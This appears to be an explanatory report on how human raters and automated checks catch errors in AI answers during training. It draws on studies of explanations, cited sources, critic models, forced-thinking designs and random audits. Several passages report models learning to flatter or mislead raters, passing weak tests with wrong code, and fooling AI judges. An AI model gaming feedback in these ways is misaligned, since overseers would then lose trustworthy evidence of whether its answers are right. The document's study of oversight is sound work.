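approval − accuracy = (share wrong × share of those approved) − (share right × share of those rejected)

Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, because approval cannot go above 100%. This limit applies to human raters too. If a model is right 20% of the time, approval can overstate its accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but if it is right 90% of the time, by no more than 10. Better models therefore leave less room for overstatement on any given task, but companies also give them harder tasks, where they are wrong more often and checking takes longer.

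*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and that this has happened in released products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, who often want to be pleased. They consider paid raters importantly different because a company can instruct them to put accuracy first.

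### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can leave raters out of the reward. A program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or runs its code on a set of tests, and rewards the model only if the answer or code passes. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. In the approval example, this method sets *x* to 1, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however polished it is.

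For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and missed errors rose much less. Zhou's comparison rewarded exact matches with the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the judge's approval didn't become inflated. The rest of Zhou's training procedure was the same, so the judge's reward must have caused the inflation.

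But an automatic check removes the problem only for what it covers. Wen and colleagues' main programming experiment also used an automatic reward, but the model could pass its two simple tests with wrong programs. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem will accept a lucky guess or a flawed derivation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only the choice of answer on the reading task, the model's arguments for its answers were generally unconvincing, and raters often marked that they were unsure.

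Shapira and colleagues would call a bias in such a reward a specification failure, meaning the developer wrote the wrong check. Developers can fix this by adding tests, but tests won't easily capture whether code will be hard to maintain.

The method is also hard to extend to answers whose quality nobody can check directly, such as creative writing, most advice and explanations, and summaries of conflicting research. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe feedback from people or AI judges as still the main approach for such answers. AI judges cost less than human raters, but Liu and colleagues found that models can learn to fool them too.

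Many answers fall partly into each group. A program could confirm that the six papers cited in the warfarin answer exist, and perhaps that a dose limit matches a drug database. A person still has to decide whether the answer covers the medicines this patient is likely to take, whether "may require closer monitoring" is a strong enough warning, and whether the papers support the answer's conclusions. If the company adds an automatic score for citations to the raters' overall score, the model will learn to cite real papers, but it will learn to describe them accurately only if enough raters read them.

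## Making a check cheaper or harder to skip

Bonuses and audits give raters a reason to open the six papers behind the warfarin answer, but a company can also change the check itself. In the cost-benefit rule, better tools can lower *c*, the effort a check takes, or raise *d*, the chance that it reveals an error. The company can also design the rating form so that raters must do some of the work before they can enter a score. Researchers have tested versions of all of these, though often on people using an AI system's advice to solve a problem rather than on raters.

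### Explanations that are quick to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Each maze had four marked exits, only one of which was real, and the AI's accuracy was usually 80%. The main measure was *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. In rating, this corresponds to missed errors.

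Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. People who saw the path could check the advice by following it, without solving the maze themselves.

In the first study, the path made no clear difference in easy mazes (10 × 10 squares) or medium ones (25 × 25), but it reduced overreliance in hard ones (50 × 50). The estimated difference in hard mazes was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76. If this is on a log-odds scale, as the yes-or-no outcome suggests, people without the path had nearly six times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. This fits the cost-benefit rule, because following the path saves a long search in a large maze but takes only a little less effort than solving a small one.

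In the second study, some people got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

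The last study measured how much pay people would give up for an easier check. They could solve a medium maze with only the AI's suggestion and earn 100 credits, or also get an explanation and earn fewer. They gave up about 19 more credits (just under 2 cents) for explanations that highlighted the path than for written ones.

These results are good evidence that people check more when checking is easier than doing the task. But the highlighted paths showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, and explanations from language models rarely do. If the warfarin answer misreports a paper, the model's explanation will probably repeat the mistake without giving the rater any visible sign of it. A quotation from the paper next to each claim would be closer to the highlighted paths, because the rater could quickly compare the two.

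Ma proposes something similar for scientific papers. Authors would publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Without one, every reader who wants to verify the paper has to work out these links, although the author usually knew them and didn't record them. With a blueprint, the author would do this work once and every later reader would save time. So far there is only a prototype, and Ma doesn't test whether people who use blueprints find more errors.

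Checking the six papers for the warfarin answer takes 20 minutes, or about 200 seconds per paper, mostly to find the right passage. If the answer quoted each passage and the rater needed only 30 seconds to compare it with the claim, the check would take 3 minutes and cost $1.50 of the rater's time. That is less than the $2 expected gain from checking when every rating is audited, so the check would then be worth making. This assumes that the quotations are genuine and that reading them exposes as many errors as reading the papers.

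### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations. In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, after seeing an answer from a fictional language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

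| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Time spent when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.9 minutes |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.1 minutes |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 1.4 minutes |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 1.4 minutes |

Explanations made people agree more with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People who saw neither agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

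People opened a source on only 22% to 28% of the questions that had sources. If the whole 10-point drop in agreement with unexplained wrong answers came from people who opened one, their agreement must have fallen by about 36 points, from 78% to 42%. Opening a source would then be a fairly effective check that most people skipped. Sources also made people more confident when the answer was wrong (5.4 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.9 without them), so some people may have felt reassured by links they never opened.

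Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was self-contradictory. A careful reader can catch this kind of error without a check, but Wen and colleagues found fewer contradictions in their reading model's arguments after the model was trained on ratings.

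*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) also found that users of several AI chat systems rarely checked references. Even on ChatGPT, where they checked most often, they clicked only about 12% of the time. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews evidence that people engage more with sources when the answer includes the supporting evidence, for instance under a drop-down button. Such a button saves a rater only a few seconds, but that can determine whether they make a very quick check.

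Kim and colleagues tested people who wanted an answer for themselves. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a task much closer to rating. Participants judged whether details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles were correct, and about 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

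Both shortcuts saved time compared with reading the full article. People given the matching paragraphs judged about as accurately as those given the full text, but people given explanations accepted more of the answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes produced objections instead. The result therefore mainly shows what happens when raters rely on an explanation that argues for the answer, as many ordinary explanations do.

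Short passages have a weakness too. Irons and colleagues found preliminary signs that the full text works better for more complex answers, and they cite earlier research in which people who used retrieved passages worked faster but missed more key information. A search for paragraphs that match the warfarin answer will find the medicines the answer mentions, but is less likely to find one it left out.

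In their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) draw a similar distinction between sources, which make an answer easier to verify, and explanations, which may only make it feel complete. They also find that general warnings that AI can make mistakes have weak and inconsistent effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, and one study found that they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A rater who knows that a model often misstates dose limits can check those and leave the rest, whereas a general warning doesn't show where to look.

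### Critiques that point to errors

A second AI system can read an answer first and tell the rater what looks wrong. Finding an error then takes less effort, and a rater with limited knowledge is more likely to recognise one.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on faulty code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, so that the location of each inserted error was known. They tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss.

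CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. The task was therefore too hard for some contractors, and more motivation alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

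When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone. These reviews contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than unaided reviews, but fewer than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they seem to have mostly filtered its output, which can remove false alarms but can't recover errors that CriticGPT missed.

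McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The comparison probably overstates how much critiques help people detect errors, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers for the first group. Some contractors may also have accepted complaints that were wrong.

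False alarms can cancel much of the benefit of using a critic. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. It flags 160 wrong answers and 240 right ones. If a rater accepts every flag, they catch most of the errors but also reject 240 correct answers. If each flag names one paper and the rater takes 200 seconds to check it, checking all 400 flags takes about 22 hours. Checking all 1,000 answers in full would take 333 hours.

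Raters could also come to treat the absence of a flag as a cue that an answer is correct. Among the 600 answers without a flag, 40 are wrong, or about 7%. A rater who initially expected 20% to be wrong now has less reason to check them, so the 40 errors will probably get through. Checking less is reasonable for the rater, but if the critic always misses the same type of error, a model trained on the ratings can learn to make it. McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

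*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a more recent Google DeepMind study, separated the evidence in an AI critique from its verdict. Paid online workers rated the accuracy of individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. A fact-checking AI searched the web for evidence, quoted it, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output.

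On sentences where the AI had low confidence, workers without help were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% (p = .023). The second group did better than unaided workers when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, and no worse when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right (about 85%) but significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing two AI arguments, one for each verdict, avoided these losses but didn't improve accuracy.

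This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because the participants were paid raters judging real AI output. It favours tools that show raters evidence without a verdict. But the benefit of evidence disappeared in a later round, when workers from the same pool had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them worse at judging the low-confidence sentences. Professional raters, who get plenty of practice, may respond more like the workers in the later round.

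Shared critiques may also make raters agree more without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people scored a conference submission after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, this could easily be chance, but a company should be cautious about treating closer agreement as a sign of better ratings. If raters all start from one critique, their mistakes are no longer independent, and a majority vote corrects fewer of them.

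### Making people think before they see advice

Some designs make it harder to avoid thinking without reducing the effort a check takes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call these *cognitive forcing functions*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

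Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| Design | Right, all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
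| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people working without AI still did much better. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% if we work backwards from the averages. Later research that Jain and colleagues review similarly suggests that step-by-step workflows can reduce blind reliance but may also lead people to reject good advice.

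A company might accept that trade-off when rating medical answers, where a missed error can do more harm than a wrongly rejected answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making reliance on the advice take more time or effort. If a person has to wait 30 seconds for the advice, accepting it without thought saves less time.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions, including the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers (p = .002) and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, which wasn't significant. But both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. They report no direct test of whether forcing helped one group more, so the evidence that it mainly helps people who enjoy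 thinking is weak.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Overall, they trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly. People who enjoy thinking disliked the designs most clearly, rating them lower for both trust and preference. They may have resented being made to do what they would have done anyway. A company can require paid raters to use a form they dislike, but the raters may look for ways around it or leave for other work.

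These participants were making decisions with advice, whereas a rater has to see the AI's answer to do the job. The closest equivalent is a form that shows the question and has the rater list the medicines they expect before it reveals the answer. This might help a pharmacist notice a missing medicine, but it would help a rater with no medical knowledge less, because their list would be mostly guesses.

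The form could also ask for proof of a check, such as the sentence in the paper that gives the dose limit. Once the rater has found the sentence, copying it takes a few seconds. This is harder to fake than opening a tab, although a rater could ask an AI tool to find the sentence. The form should ask for it whether the rater accepts or rejects the answer. When Beck and colleagues required extra work only for rejections, people rejected fewer figures and missed more errors.

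### Forty minutes for ten answers

Even with good tools, raters will often have more answers than they can check. Suppose a rater has read ten answers and has 40 minutes left. A full check takes 20 minutes and, for simplicity, always settles whether the answer is right. If the rater divides the time equally, each answer gets 4 minutes and no check is finished. The rater could instead choose two answers at random and settle both.

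In the approval example, this difference could decide whether training rewards plain right answers or polished wrong ones. The plain right answer wins only if raters complete more than one check in six. Fully checking two answers in ten just exceeds that threshold, but unfinished checks don't count toward it, even if raters start one on all ten answers.

Random selection also helps the company estimate how many answers are wrong. Two checks by one rater are too few for this, because if 20% of answers are wrong, there is still a 64% chance that both checked answers are right. But if 50 raters each check two random answers, the company has 100 results, and an observed error rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Checking answers that look suspicious wouldn't give a fair estimate, because those answers are probably wrong more often than the rest.

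The drawback is that raters still score eight of the ten answers from reading and cues, without a full check. If two of the ten answers are wrong, two random checks find 0.4 errors on average. A rater who can pick out answers with a 40% chance of being wrong would find twice as many by checking two of those instead. Random selection may also skip an answer that could seriously hurt a patient. The company should record which answers the raters checked so it can give those scores more weight.

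If a 5-second click on a citation exposes one error in four, clicking once in each of the ten answers takes 50 seconds and finds 0.5 errors on average, slightly more than the two full checks. It then makes sense to check every answer quickly and spend the remaining time on a few full checks. Dividing the time equally wastes it only where a partial check reveals nothing.

Jain and colleagues tested a way to choose which sentences people should rate. An AI rated the sentences it was confident about, and people rated the remaining 280 of 1,918. Together they were 89.3% accurate on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's evidence, but practice may explain part of that rise, because accuracy also rose to 90.3% in the later round with people who didn't see the evidence.

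This method leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. The published figures imply that the AI misrated about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it rated alone. Even if people had rated the other 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

Random checks can reveal how common those mistakes are. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use cheap automated checkers to accept or reject clear cases and save an expensive, reliable check for uncertain ones. They also run the expensive check on a small random share of the clear cases, because otherwise wrongly accepted answers would go undetected. They weight each result by how unlikely the check was, so if the system checks one in ten accepted answers and finds three errors, it counts them as 30.

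Hajihashemi and Shen tested the method with automated checkers on reasoning and factual tasks, so their results don't show how well human raters would do. A rater could still divide the 40 minutes the same way, fully checking the most doubtful answer and one chosen at random from the other nine. At the error rates above, the doubtful answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and the random one a little under 20%, so the two checks find just under 0.6 errors on average. The company gets half as many random checks, so it needs twice as many raters to estimate the error rate with the same precision.
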